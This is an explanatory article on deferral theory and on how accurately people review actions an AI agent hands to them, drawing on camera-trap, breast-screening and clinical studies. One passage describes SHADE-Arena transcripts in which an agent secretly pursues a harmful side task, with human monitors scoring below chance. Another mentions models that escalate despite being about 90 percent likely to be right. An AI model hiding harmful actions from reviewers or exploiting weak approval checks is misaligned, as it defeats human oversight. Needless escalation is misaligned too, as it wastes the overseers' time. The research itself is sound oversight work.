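# How accurately people judge the actions an AI agent refers to them

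## What deferral theory assumes about the human reviewer

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and calling other software. Some of these actions cause harm when they are mistaken, and a few cause irreversible harm. Developers therefore build many agents to pause before a risky action and ask a person to allow or refuse it. The request is called an approval prompt, the person who answers it is the reviewer, and handing over the decision is called deferral.

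Suppose a user tells a coding agent to free up disk space. After a dozen steps, the agent is about to delete a directory that it has classified as a cache. It can delete the directory, leave it alone, or stop and show the user the command. Stopping takes some of the user's time, and it helps only if the user can tell whether the directory is a cache or the only copy of somebody's data.

Long before AI agents existed, statisticians studied when a machine should hand over a decision. The earliest rule compares the machine's chance of error with the penalty for not answering. Later rules also include the person's chance of error, which someone has to estimate, and the rules are only as good as that estimate.

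### The reject option

The earliest deferral rule does not include the human reviewer. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recounts that in 1957 C. K. Chow derived the best possible behaviour for a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. This permission to decline is called the reject option. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave a general relation between how often such a classifier errs and how often it declines.

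Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule in modern form. For each input, the classifier should answer if the expected loss of its best available answer is below the loss from declining, and decline if it is above. If the two are equal, it can do either. When a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, the classifier should answer only if the most likely category has a probability above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers when it is more than 80 percent sure. The decision is the same whether the true probability is 88 or 96 percent, so *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) avoids estimating the probabilities exactly.

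Some designers can't assign a loss to declining a case. They can instead set a maximum error rate for the answered cases and have the system answer as many as possible, or set the share of cases the system must decide itself, called its coverage, and minimize the errors on them. Franc and colleagues proved that all these problems have the same kind of solution: the system ranks inputs by expected loss, answers those below a threshold and declines those above it. It may need to choose at random, but only for inputs exactly at the threshold. Withholding answers in this way is commonly called selective prediction.

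The single number c has to cover everything that happens to a declined case. Some recent rules for agents make the same simplification. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had language models make a prediction and then either implement it or escalate to a human. A wrong implementation carries a penalty of c_w, and an escalation carries a penalty of c_ℓ for the person's time, so a well-calibrated model should escalate whenever its chance of being right falls below 1 − c_ℓ/c_w. If the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for an escalation, the threshold is 75 percent. The eight models they tested had very different thresholds: two tended to go ahead at little better than even odds, while several tended to escalate even when they were about 90 percent likely to be right.

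The person in this set-up cannot be wrong, because their recorded preference defines the right answer. This assumption is sensible for predicting which of two films somebody will like better, one of the tasks in the study, but less so for a deletion command, which a user may approve without understanding.

A cost model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has the same gap. In this model, a fraction *a* of an agent's actions runs without review, each review costs *c_r*, and each unreviewed action carries an expected harm *h*, which grows as unreviewed errors build on one another. In the simplest version, which leaves out that growth, the best policy is to review every action if *h* exceeds *c_r* and none otherwise. The model has no term for a reviewer who looks at a harmful action and lets it through. If the reviewer missed half of the harmful actions, review would be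 worthwhile only when *h* is more than twice *c_r*.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that someone still has to decide the cases a model declines, and that person is better at some cases than at others. They imagined a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on the unpigmented kind. Under the reject option, it passes those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, this adds errors, and the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They proposed training the model on the errors of the whole system, including the person's, and called this learning to defer. They also proved that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's loss is the same on every input.

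Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the idea the form in which later papers commonly restate it. Training has to produce two functions. A classifier h(x) gives an answer for the input x, and a rejector r(x) equals 0 when the classifier decides and 1 when the person does. Write y for the right answer and M for the person's answer. The combined loss is

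$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\;+\;\mathbb{1}[M\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\,\big]$$

Each symbol 𝟙[·] equals 1 when the statement in its brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The loss is therefore just the share of cases that the pair gets wrong: the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps, plus the person's errors on the cases it hands over. To make it as small as possible, take each x separately and give it to whichever of the two is likelier to be right. The best rule is to defer exactly when

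$$\Pr(M=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_{k}\,\Pr(y=k\mid x)$$

The left side is the reviewer's chance of being right on this input, and the right side is the best possible classifier's chance. If asking the reviewer has a cost c, the left side becomes the reviewer's chance minus c.

An agent therefore should not simply ask wherever it is least certain. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), stresses this point. An agent with a 60 percent chance of being right should go ahead if its reviewer would be right only 55 percent of the time. An agent with a 95 percent chance should still ask a reviewer who would be right 99 percent of the time, provided asking takes little enough time and effort.

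The system has to learn the left side of that inequality. Mozannar and Sontag's method treats "defer" as one more category alongside the real ones. Training raises the score of the correct category on every example, and raises the score of "defer" only on examples where the person's recorded answer was right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the ideal solution to this training problem scores "defer" highest in exactly the cases where the rule requires deferral. The system therefore learns about its reviewer only from past cases that include the reviewer's answers.

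### What the rule takes for granted

Deferral theory allows a reviewer's accuracy to vary with the case x, and that variation is the reason to have the method at all. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) write in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that existing methods treat human experts as "static oracles with constant performance". That is fair as a remark about change over time, but not about differences between cases. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, on small photographs, a simulated annotator built from the labels of real crowd workers was right on about 95 percent of images overall. It was right on 91.0 percent of the cats and 97.8 percent of the horses, a difference that a rejector can use.

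The theory needs past decisions to reveal the reviewer's accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag's training examples are drawn independently from the population of cases that the system will meet, and each includes both the right answer and the person's answer. However, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that in a running system, the person's correctness is known only for the inputs that the system deferred. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model backed by a limited pool of human experts, where even this feedback comes late. Approval prompts add another difficulty, because a refused action does not run, and often nobody learns whether it would have done any harm. Wrong refusals can then go undiscovered for good unless somebody plants test actions already known to be harmful or harmless.

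The theory also assumes that the reviewer's accuracy stays constant. Madras and colleagues describe the human decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box", and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines an expert as "a fixed predictor" whose errors incur a weighted penalty, plus a constant penalty for asking. This implies that the reviewer gives the three-hundredth case of the day the same quality of attention as the first. Some newer methods, including those of Zhang and Mou, let the reviewer's accuracy depend on time or workload. The penalty for asking can also vary. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, it depends on how busy the experts are.

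A less visible assumption is that people judge a case equally accurately whether or not a machine deferred it to them. Madras and colleagues model the person's answer as a function of the input and some side information, but not of whether the machine deferred the case. In the theory, a doctor is as accurate on a scan the machine deferred as on the same scan read in routine work. This assumption lets researchers train on archived decisions. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) noted that most earlier work relied on it. When they tested it, people's accuracy depended on what they were told about the machine's decision. The founding experiments could not have found this effect. Madras and colleagues used "semi-synthetic" data because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate, and Mozannar and Sontag simulated all of their experts.

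Deferral theory allows the person to have side information, which the model lacks. A doctor, for example, can order another test, and Mou and colleagues observe that such an expert may beat even the best possible classifier. A reviewer of agent actions often knows less than the agent. The agent has its trajectory, the full sequence of its steps and their results, while the reviewer may have only one command and a sentence of explanation. There are exceptions, such as when only the user knows that a directory holds a thesis. The deferral rule still applies when the reviewer knows less, since this only lowers the reviewer's chance of being right on x. But that chance can't be reliably estimated from people who saw more than the reviewer will see.

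### Why one accuracy figure is too coarse

The deferral rule in its simplest form counts every error as 1. Approvals have two kinds of error with very different prices, so they need separate rates. The catch rate is the share of harmful or unauthorized actions that the reviewer refuses. The miss rate, m, is the share of them that the reviewer approves, which is one minus the catch rate. The false refusal rate, f, is the share of legitimate actions that the reviewer refuses. How much each rate contributes to overall accuracy depends on the base rate, the share of actions shown to the reviewer that are in fact harmful. With q for the base rate,

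$$\text{accuracy}=q(1-m)+(1-q)(1-f)$$

When q is small, the first term contributes little. Suppose one action in a hundred is harmful. A reviewer who approves every prompt unread is right 99 percent of the time but catches no harmful actions. A careful reviewer who catches 95 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly refuses 10 percent of the good ones is right only about 90 percent of the time. The agent's default of going ahead is also more accurate than the careful reviewer, so under the simple rule the agent would never ask. This happens because accuracy counts every error equally. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss lets a designer weight errors in any way, but the designer has to know m and f separately to use those weights.

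Automated monitors that flag agent actions for people raise the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that overall accuracy is especially misleading for these monitors when most actions are benign, since even a 1 percent false-positive rate produces 10,000 false alarms over a million benign actions.

Reporting the catch rate alone would not solve this problem, because the rate can rise for two reasons. A reviewer may become better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, or may just become readier to refuse. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies to people who monitor AI systems. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) calls the first sensitivity and treats the second as the threshold of evidence that a person sets before deciding. Two reviewers with the same overall score can differ on both.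 A catch rate of 95 percent is impressive with a false refusal rate of 10 percent, but it shows almost no skill with one of 90 percent, since a person who refused 95 percent of actions at random would catch as many harmful ones. The remedies also differ. A reviewer who approves too readily may need a different instruction, but one who cannot see the relevant cue, because the interface hides it or leaves too little time, will not improve by being stricter.

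### Asking, acting and refusing compared

Treating the error rates separately reduces the agent's choice to a short calculation. Let q now be the chance that the action being considered is harmful, H the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, B the loss from blocking a harmless action, and c the loss from one review.

If the agent acts without asking, it loses H when the action is harmful, for an average loss of qH. If it drops the action without asking, it loses B when the action was fine, for an average loss of (1 − q)B. If it asks, it loses H when the reviewer approves a harmful action, which has probability qm, and B when the reviewer refuses a fine one, which has probability (1 − q)f. The review itself adds a loss of c, whatever the reviewer decides.

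In an invented example that shows the sizes involved, the chance of harm is 1 percent, H = 1000, B = 5 and c = 1. The reviewer is the careful one described earlier, so m = 0.05 and f = 0.10.

| Choice | Expected cost | With the invented figures |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | qH | 10.00 |
| Refuse without asking | (1 − q)B | 4.95 |
| Ask the reviewer | qmH + (1 − q)fB + c | 0.50 + 0.495 + 1 ≈ 2.0 |

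Asking is clearly better than letting the agent act. About half of the cost of asking is the reviewer's time, and the other half is the reviewer's mistakes, split almost equally between missed harm and blocked work. A reviewer who approves everything unread (m = 1, f = 0) would raise the cost of asking to 11. That is worse than letting the agent act, because all of the harm still happens and the reviewer has also spent time.

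If the other figures stay the same and the reviewer's miss rate rises above about 35 percent, dropping the action becomes better than asking. Asking would remain better than acting alone until the miss rate reached about 85 percent, but the lower threshold is the relevant one for an agent that can always leave an action undone. On figures like these, the case for approval prompts therefore depends on whether real reviewers miss fewer than about a third of the harmful actions they see.

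The reviewer's mistakes also change which actions the agent should ask about. With a perfect reviewer and the same assumed numbers, it should ask whenever the chance of harm is between 0.1 and 80 percent. With the careful but fallible reviewer, that range shrinks to roughly 0.16 to 6.4 percent. Above that range the agent should refuse without asking, because a benefit of 5 doesn't justify a one-in-twenty chance of missing a harm of 1000. This contradicts the ordinary intuition that the more alarming an action looks, the more it needs a person's decision. The exact limits mean little because the numbers are invented, and a larger B would raise the upper limit. But in general, a miss rate that does no damage on routine prompts can make asking the wrong choice on dangerous ones.

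The calculation covers one action, but an agent takes many in sequence. Lin and colleagues note that an irreversible step can leave the agent with no good way to continue, so a reviewer helps most before the agent takes it and less as side effects accumulate. Even when the risk of failure is the same at two moments, a reviewer may be able to salvage more at one than at the other. The reduction in harm from a refusal, as used in the formula, therefore depends on when the agent asks.

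The formula also needs the values of m and f for the prompts a reviewer actually gets, under the conditions in which they arrive. A test that gives a rested reviewer full information and a fair sample of cases could produce values that are too low. Missing context may raise both rates, because a command can look harmless or alarming to somebody who has not seen the steps that led to it. Hard cases may also raise both, because an agent that defers selectively does not send its reviewer an average sample, and the cases it defers may be difficult for people for the same reasons they are difficult for the agent. High volume mainly risks raising the miss rate, since a person who has just approved two hundred harmless prompts may approve the next one without reading it.

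## Camera-trap images: people and the model fail on the same cases

Ecologists photograph wildlife with camera traps, which take a picture whenever something moves in front of them. Wind and heat also set them off, so about seven in ten pictures from the Snapshot Serengeti project contain no animal, and someone has to remove those before anyone can identify species. Bondi and colleagues gave this job to a model that passes its doubtful pictures to people. They recruited new participants and measured their accuracy on the pictures the model had passed on. This accuracy, which a deferral rule depends on, was far lower than the project's old records suggested.

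### How the system chose what to defer

The model combines several classifiers and gives each image x a score m(x) between 0 and 1, which is higher the more likely the image is to contain an animal. The system defers when the score falls between two thresholds,

$$\theta_1\le m(x)\le\theta_2,$$

and otherwise uses the model's answer. To set the thresholds, Bondi and colleagues tried a grid of pairs and looked for the one that made the model and people together most accurate, while limiting how many images people would have to see. Labels that volunteers had already given the images stood in for the people's answers.

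Measured against these labels, people appeared very reliable. Individual volunteers agreed with the consensus label on about 96 percent of images, and the model agreed on 97.2 percent. A rule that always picked the right answer when either the volunteer or the model had it would have reached 99.4 percent.

Bondi and colleagues chose to defer about 1 percent of images to people. For a project that collects roughly 100,000 images a month, that is about 1,000 images. At ten seconds each, checking them takes about three hours, while checking every image would take about 300.

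In a test set of about 150,000 images, the rule deferred 1,297. The model was right on 97.8 percent of the images it kept but only 57.7 percent of the deferred ones, and guessing would give about 50 percent. The rule had clearly found images on which the model did little better than guessing. The volunteers' average accuracy is almost no evidence of whether people could judge those images. If a system defers one case in a hundred, a reviewer can be wrong on every deferred case and still average 99 percent across all cases.

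### Four ways to show a deferred image

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. After training and ten practice images, each participant judged 80 deferred images on a scale from definitely no animal to definitely an animal. Twenty images came with no message, twenty with a notice that the model had deferred, twenty with the model's prediction, and twenty with both the notice and the prediction. The researchers varied which images appeared with which message and did not tell participants that the model had deferred all 80.

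They also balanced the sample to include equal numbers of animals the model had found, animals it had missed, empty scenes it had recognized and empty scenes it had mistaken for animals. The model was therefore right on exactly half of the images.

| What participants saw | Share of images judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Image only | 58.4% |
| Image and deferral notice | 61.9% |
| Image and model's prediction | about 56.5% |
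| Image, notice and prediction | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues give for pairs of conditions. All four are far below 96 percent.

The deferral notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took it as a sign that the image was hard and concentrated more, and they suggest collecting response times to learn why it helped. The effect may not carry over to other tasks, since clinicians missed more diagnoses under deferral in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025).

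Showing people the model's prediction made them less accurate. Without it, participants were right on 66.3 percent of the images the model had classified correctly but only 50.5 percent of those it had misclassified, which is about chance. Showing the prediction without a deferral notice raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9 percent, when the model was wrong.

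The loss was larger than the gain because a wrong prediction could change more answers than a right one. When the model was right, about two-thirds of participants' answers already agreed with it, so its prediction could improve only the remaining third. When it was wrong, half of the answers were correct and could be changed to wrong ones. Seeing the model's prediction also raised participants' agreement with it by 11.6 points when they had low confidence in their answers, compared with 4.5 points when they had high confidence.

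An approval prompt is most like the version with both the notice and the prediction, because it shows the reviewer that the agent has stopped to ask and which action it favours. Unlike a guess about a photograph, the command can hardly be hidden from the reviewer, who is supposed to approve it.

### Accuracy on the images the system would really defer

The 58.4 percent comes from a sample in which the model was right half the time. On the images that the system naturally defers, the model is right 57.7 percent of the time, and people do better where the model is right. A simple reweighting, which is a calculation from the published figures and not a result that Bondi and colleagues report, corrects for this:

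$$0.577\times 66.3\%+0.423\times 50.5\%\approx 59.6\%$$

People would therefore be right on about 60 percent of the deferred images, two points more than the model. The model got about 549 of the 1,297 deferred test images wrong. People would correct about 277 of these errors but would also get about 252 of the model's 748 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 25 images. An estimate based on the volunteers' average accuracy of 96 percent would have put the gain at about 500.

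This estimate is for people who see only the image. Bondi and colleagues attribute the 66.3 and 50.5 percent to both conditions in which people saw no prediction, but the two figures average 58.4 percent, the score for the image alone. If the deferral notice helps about equally whether the model is right or wrong, the estimate rises to roughly 63 percent and the net gain to about 70 images.

The same figures give a break-even point for deferral. If the model is right on a share p of a set of images, people are right on 0.663p + 0.505(1 − p), which is more than p only while p is below about 0.60. For images like these, deferring to people improves accuracy only where the model is right less than about 60 percent of the time, even before counting the time people spend. A rule that used the volunteers' average accuracy would defer whenever the model was less than 96 percent sure. People would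 score higher on easier images, so the break-even point varies, but the average sets it much too high for the hard ones.

The sample had only 80 images, so a two-point advantage over the model is too small to rely on. The calculation also assumes that all the images the model got right were equally easy for people, and likewise all the images it got wrong. But people may find it easier to confirm a visible animal than an empty scene, and the proportions of the two may differ between the natural deferred set and the sample. The overall split was at least close, with 603 deferred images containing animals and 694 empty.

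The comparison with 96 percent is looser because that figure describes the project's volunteers, while the experiment used paid crowd workers with a few minutes of training. Each volunteer's answer also helped form the consensus that counted as correct, which inflates their measured accuracy. Balancing the sample explains very little of the drop, since undoing it changes the result by only about one point. Two specialists in the Serengeti images took the same survey and also did better with the deferral notice, but two people are too few to show how experts in general would score.

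### Why the errors coincide, and when they need not

Asking a person loses most of its value because the images the model is unsure about are hard for people too. When an animal is camouflaged, far away or mostly outside the frame, the picture contains too little information for anyone to judge it well. People and models may also rely on the same cues, so a rock shaped like a resting animal can fool both.

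Some of the shared errors may come from wrong labels. The cameras often took three pictures in a row, and all three received the same label even if the animal had left by the last one. When Bondi and colleagues checked 400 training images, they found three labelled as containing an animal where none was visible. Although that is under 1 percent, the deferred set is also under 1 percent of the images, so mislabelled images could make up a noticeable part of it if they tended to receive middling scores. A participant who correctly saw no animal in one of them would be counted as wrong along with the model.

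Within the deferred set, people's errors overlap modestly with the model's. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) describes how to measure such overlap with Cohen's kappa, which takes how often two judges are both right or both wrong and corrects for the agreement their accuracy alone would produce. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. In the balanced sample, people and the model were both right or both wrong on about 58 percent of judgements, against 50 percent expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.16.

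Because of the balancing, the model's answer carried no information about the right one, so whatever participants scored above 50 percent without seeing a prediction was their own contribution. Research on ordinary image recognition also suggests that people can add something another model would not. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that neural networks agree with one another in their errors even more than people do, and *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that a suitable pairing of human and machine significantly outperformed any pair of machines. People can still judge the deferred cases poorly, even if they give a better second opinion than another model would.

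The overlap should shrink when the person knows something that the model does not. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah propose testing for such knowledge by checking whether an expert can tell apart cases that look the same to the algorithm. If so, the expert is using information that the algorithm lacks. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) studies teams in which a person and an algorithm observe different features and the person decides when to delegate. Such a team can perform far better with the algorithm that suits it best than with the one that is most accurate alone.

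People and models can also have different strengths on the same image. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early fibrosis. Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, studied the reverse of deferral, in which an AI system decides the breast scans that radiologists are unsure about. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a scan with cancer receives a higher risk score than a scan without. When the more severe of the radiologist's and the system's judgements decided the uncertain scans, the AUC was 88.4 percent, compared with 83.0 percent for radiologists alone.

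How much a reviewer's errors overlap with the agent's therefore depends on whether the reviewer knows something the agent does not. A reviewer who sees only the command is more like the participants looking at a dark photograph.

### Deferred cases in breast screening

Studies of deferral in breast screening are much larger, but most rely on archived readings. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated a system that decides the mammograms it is confident about and refers the rest to a radiologist. On data from two German screening sites it had not seen before, the system could clear 63 percent of exams automatically. The system and radiologist together found 89.8 percent of the cancers, compared with 87.2 percent for a single radiologist, and raised fewer false alarms.

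For the referred exams, Leibig and colleagues used decisions that radiologists had made years before, without AI. Their main results cover the AI and radiologists combined and the exams that the AI kept, but not the radiologists' accuracy on the referred exams alone. The archive also contained only cancers that screening had detected, which excluded any that both of the original radiologists missed. The study therefore could not count the cases where the radiologists and the AI would both have failed.

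A Dutch study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues did include cancers that appeared between screening rounds. The study's AI system deferred about 62 percent of exams to the usual pair of radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The AI performed much worse on these exams, with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.96 on the exams it was certain about.

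The radiologists do not seem to have had the same weakness. In the whole archive, screening found 332 of 366 known cancers, or 91 percent. Even if the radiologists had caught every cancer in the exams where the AI was certain, they would still have needed to catch roughly 84 percent where it was uncertain to reach that average. They caught 88.9 percent where the AI was certain, which suggests that they did about as well where it was not. This is again a calculation, and it assumes that the half of the archive used for testing resembles the whole.

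The share of cases deferred explains part of the contrast with the camera traps. A system that defers 62 percent of its cases sends people something close to their ordinary work, so their average accuracy is a fair guide to how well they will judge those cases. That average becomes less useful to the designer as the agent defers more selectively, because people see less typical cases. At 1 percent, they see only the extremes.

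Neither mammography study tested how radiologists behave when they know that a machine has selected their cases. Google DeepMind (2023) acknowledged the same gap in its work on CoDoC, a deferral system it developed on historical clinical data. At least one live trial has tested a similar arrangement. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study in which radiologists read only about a third of the exams. Cancer detection rose by 15 percent, and the number of women called back rose by nearly as much. But the AI selected those exams for high risk rather than for its own uncertainty, so the result does not show how well people read cases on which a model is uncertain.

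### Hard questions and suspicious agents

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested people on a much wider range of problems. More than 420 crowd workers answered questions that required knowledge, fact-checking, reading long texts or detecting deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the same questions and stated its confidence. On the eight question sets used to test deferral, individual people were right 43.5 percent of the time and the model 68.9 percent.

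On the questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy fell to 28.4 percent overall, and it fell in seven of the eight sets. Part of the overall drop occurred because a larger share of these questions came from a set that people found hard throughout. If people had kept their usual accuracy on each set, their overall accuracy would still have fallen to about 39 percent. The remaining drop of nearly 11 points is a better estimate of the effect of difficulty.

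The model's accuracy fell further, to 37.7 percent, so people came closer to matching it but still scored lower. They were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of all questions. Together with the overall scores, this means that a majority vote of the participants was right on roughly 60 percent of the questions the model answered correctly and 29 percent of those it got wrong. This gap is wider than in the camera-trap experiment, although these participants could search the internet and answered without seeing the model's output.

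In one of the sets, participants did something close to the work of an agent's reviewer. They read transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an AI agent performs an ordinary task and may also secretly carry out a harmful one, and decided whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious. On the 106 transcripts in the set, they were right 43.8 percent of the time, worse than a coin flip, and the model was right 57.8 percent of the time.

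On the six test transcripts where the model was least confident, people gave 4 right answers out of 18, while the model was right on five of the six. Six transcripts are far too few to establish how accuracy changes with difficulty, but they illustrate that the model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on their three deception sets combined, where the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. An agent that used such confidence to decide when to ask would choose its cases almost at random.

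These participants judged finished runs, while an approval prompt concerns one pending action. None of the studies discussed here measured how accuracy on single agent actions changes with difficulty. The camera-trap result makes it plausible that accuracy drops on harder actions, but the size of the drop for approval prompts is unknown. The hardest actions to review may also be hard in a way that no photograph is. For example, a step may look harmless but complete a violation begun several steps earlier.

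## Hospital clinicians: how being told the AI abstained changes their errors

In the camera-trap experiment, telling people that the model had deferred made them slightly more accurate. When Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians a similar notice, the clinicians left more illnesses untreated than they had without AI. Their study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (posted in 2025, revised in 2026), tested the common assumption that people judge a deferred case as they would without AI.

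### One patient, three decisions

The simulated patients had acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath with three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A patient can have any combination of the three conditions, or none, so the clinician makes three separate decisions and the AI makes three predictions. The AI can abstain on COPD, for example, and still give scores for pneumonia and heart failure, whereas the camera-trap model either made a single prediction or abstained.

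Jabbour and colleagues built 45 written cases from real patients' records, with histories, laboratory results and chest X-rays. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the right diagnoses. The 259 clinicians, from nine US states, each judged nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the AI scored each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores likely to mislead them, and could continue only after confirming that a deferral was not an opinion either way about the patient.

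The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. They hid 28 of the 135 predictions, and the AI was right on only about 10 percent of these. It was right on 91 percent of the rest, which implies that about ten wrong predictions stayed visible, although the main text describes all the wrong predictions as hidden. A working system would not know the diagnoses and would have to rely on something like the model's confidence. Using the diagnoses let the researchers study how clinicians react to deferral without also testing how well a system chooses what to defer, but it meant that almost any clinician would beat the AI on the deferred cases.

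Even so, the hidden predictions were for conditions that clinicians also found hard. Without AI, they chose the right treatment 62 percent of the time for these conditions and 76 percent for the others.

### Fewer needless treatments, but no fewer missed ones

The main results cover only conditions for which the researchers had marked the predictions as harmful. A false negative is a condition the patient has but the clinician does not diagnose or treat, and a false positive is one the clinician diagnoses or treats but the patient does not have.

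| Outcome | No AI | All predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment false negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment false positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnostic false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnostic false positives | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Wrong predictions lowered clinicians' treatment accuracy from 62 to 50 percent. Withholding them raised it to 55 percent, and the remaining gap from 62 percent was not statistically significant. Accuracy recovered because false positives fell almost to their original level. False negatives stayed about as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, and their rise from 31 to 42 percent was significant. That rise is worrying for these patients because leaving respiratory failure untreated may do more harm than treating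 a condition the patient does not have.

The evidence for this increase has some weaknesses. Before collecting data, Jabbour and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan, with diagnostic accuracy, not treatment, as the primary outcome. Diagnostic accuracy recovered to 62 percent, almost its baseline of 63, and the rise in diagnostic false negatives was not significant. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 31 to 53 percent for treatment false negatives under deferral. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each outcome, so the figures do not combine exactly. Error rates of 42 and 41 percent would imply an accuracy of 58 or 59 percent, not 55.

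The order of the cases is a larger problem. Every clinician judged the cases without AI first, so the comparison with the baseline mixes the effect of deferral with any effect of being further into the survey. The survey took about 20 minutes, which makes serious tiredness unlikely, but clinicians may have hurried. A group that judged all nine cases without AI would have separated the two effects. Random assignment avoids this problem only for the comparison between the two AI groups, and their false negative rates were nearly identical.

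After collecting the data, the researchers also found that a fault in how the survey selected cases had shown some clinicians the same patient twice. They ran a new analysis to check whether this affected the findings, which did not change, and they kept all the responses. If anything, the repeats would probably have hidden an effect, since a clinician who recognized a patient might have given the same answer again.

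### Clinicians who had used such tools before

At the end of the survey, clinicians reported whether they had ever used a clinical decision support tool. Among the 181 who had not, the rate of treatment false negatives rose from 30 to 43 percent when they were told the AI had abstained. Among the 78 who had, the rate rose only from 35 to 37 percent. Clinicians who have used such tools may have learned not to infer anything from an abstention.

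This comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not test it for significance because the groups were too small. Only 37 experienced clinicians were in the deferral group. The experienced clinicians were also older, more often male, and more often physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Professional role alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since false negatives rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 among the others. But the difference is much smaller for diagnoses, where false negatives rose by 5 points among experienced clinicians and 8 among inexperienced ones. The comparison is a reason to study training, but it is not yet evidence that experience protects against the effect.

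### Why a missing prediction might lead to a missed illness

One of two explanations Jabbour and colleagues suggest is that clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the AI had found no disease. All the clinicians had confirmed that a deferral did not mean this, but someone can pick the right definition on an instruction page and still feel reassured a few minutes later when the AI gives no answer.

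The other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and nothing for heart failure, pneumonia comes to mind first as the cause of the patient's breathlessness. The clinician may then treat for pneumonia and give heart failure too little thought.

A clinician who reads a deferral as "no disease" should become less willing to diagnose the condition, which would raise false negatives and lower false positives. The diagnoses followed this pattern, with false negatives up 7 points and false positives down 7. In signal detection theory, that looks more like a stricter threshold than a worse ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. The treatments did not follow the pattern, because false negatives rose but false positives did not fall.

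Availability bias, by contrast, should be strongest when the AI shows a high score for another condition and should disappear when the AI defers on all three. An experiment that sometimes withheld one score and sometimes all three could therefore distinguish between the two explanations.

### Why a similar notice helped with camera traps

The number of predictions is one plausible reason for the different results. A person looking at a photograph has only one question to answer, so a deferral can't draw their attention to a competing answer. Jabbour and colleagues emphasize this difference.

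The two experiments also made different comparisons. Bondi and colleagues mixed the images without a message among the others, and participants already knew that an AI was helping to sort them, so they measured the effect of adding a notice when people are already working with an AI. The clinicians' baseline came before the survey had introduced the AI tool, so their results combine the effect of the notice with the effect of working with an AI at all. Working with an AI might make people less accurate, and a notice might then recover part of the loss, in which case the two results would not conflict.

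The conflict may also come partly from what the researchers measured. The camera-trap result is overall accuracy on equal numbers of scenes with and without animals, without separate rates for missed animals and false alarms. If the notice made people more likely to answer "no animal", they would miss more animals but raise fewer false alarms. These changes could cancel out, or accuracy could rise if people had been reporting animals too often. The improvement therefore does not rule out an increase in misses like the clinicians'.

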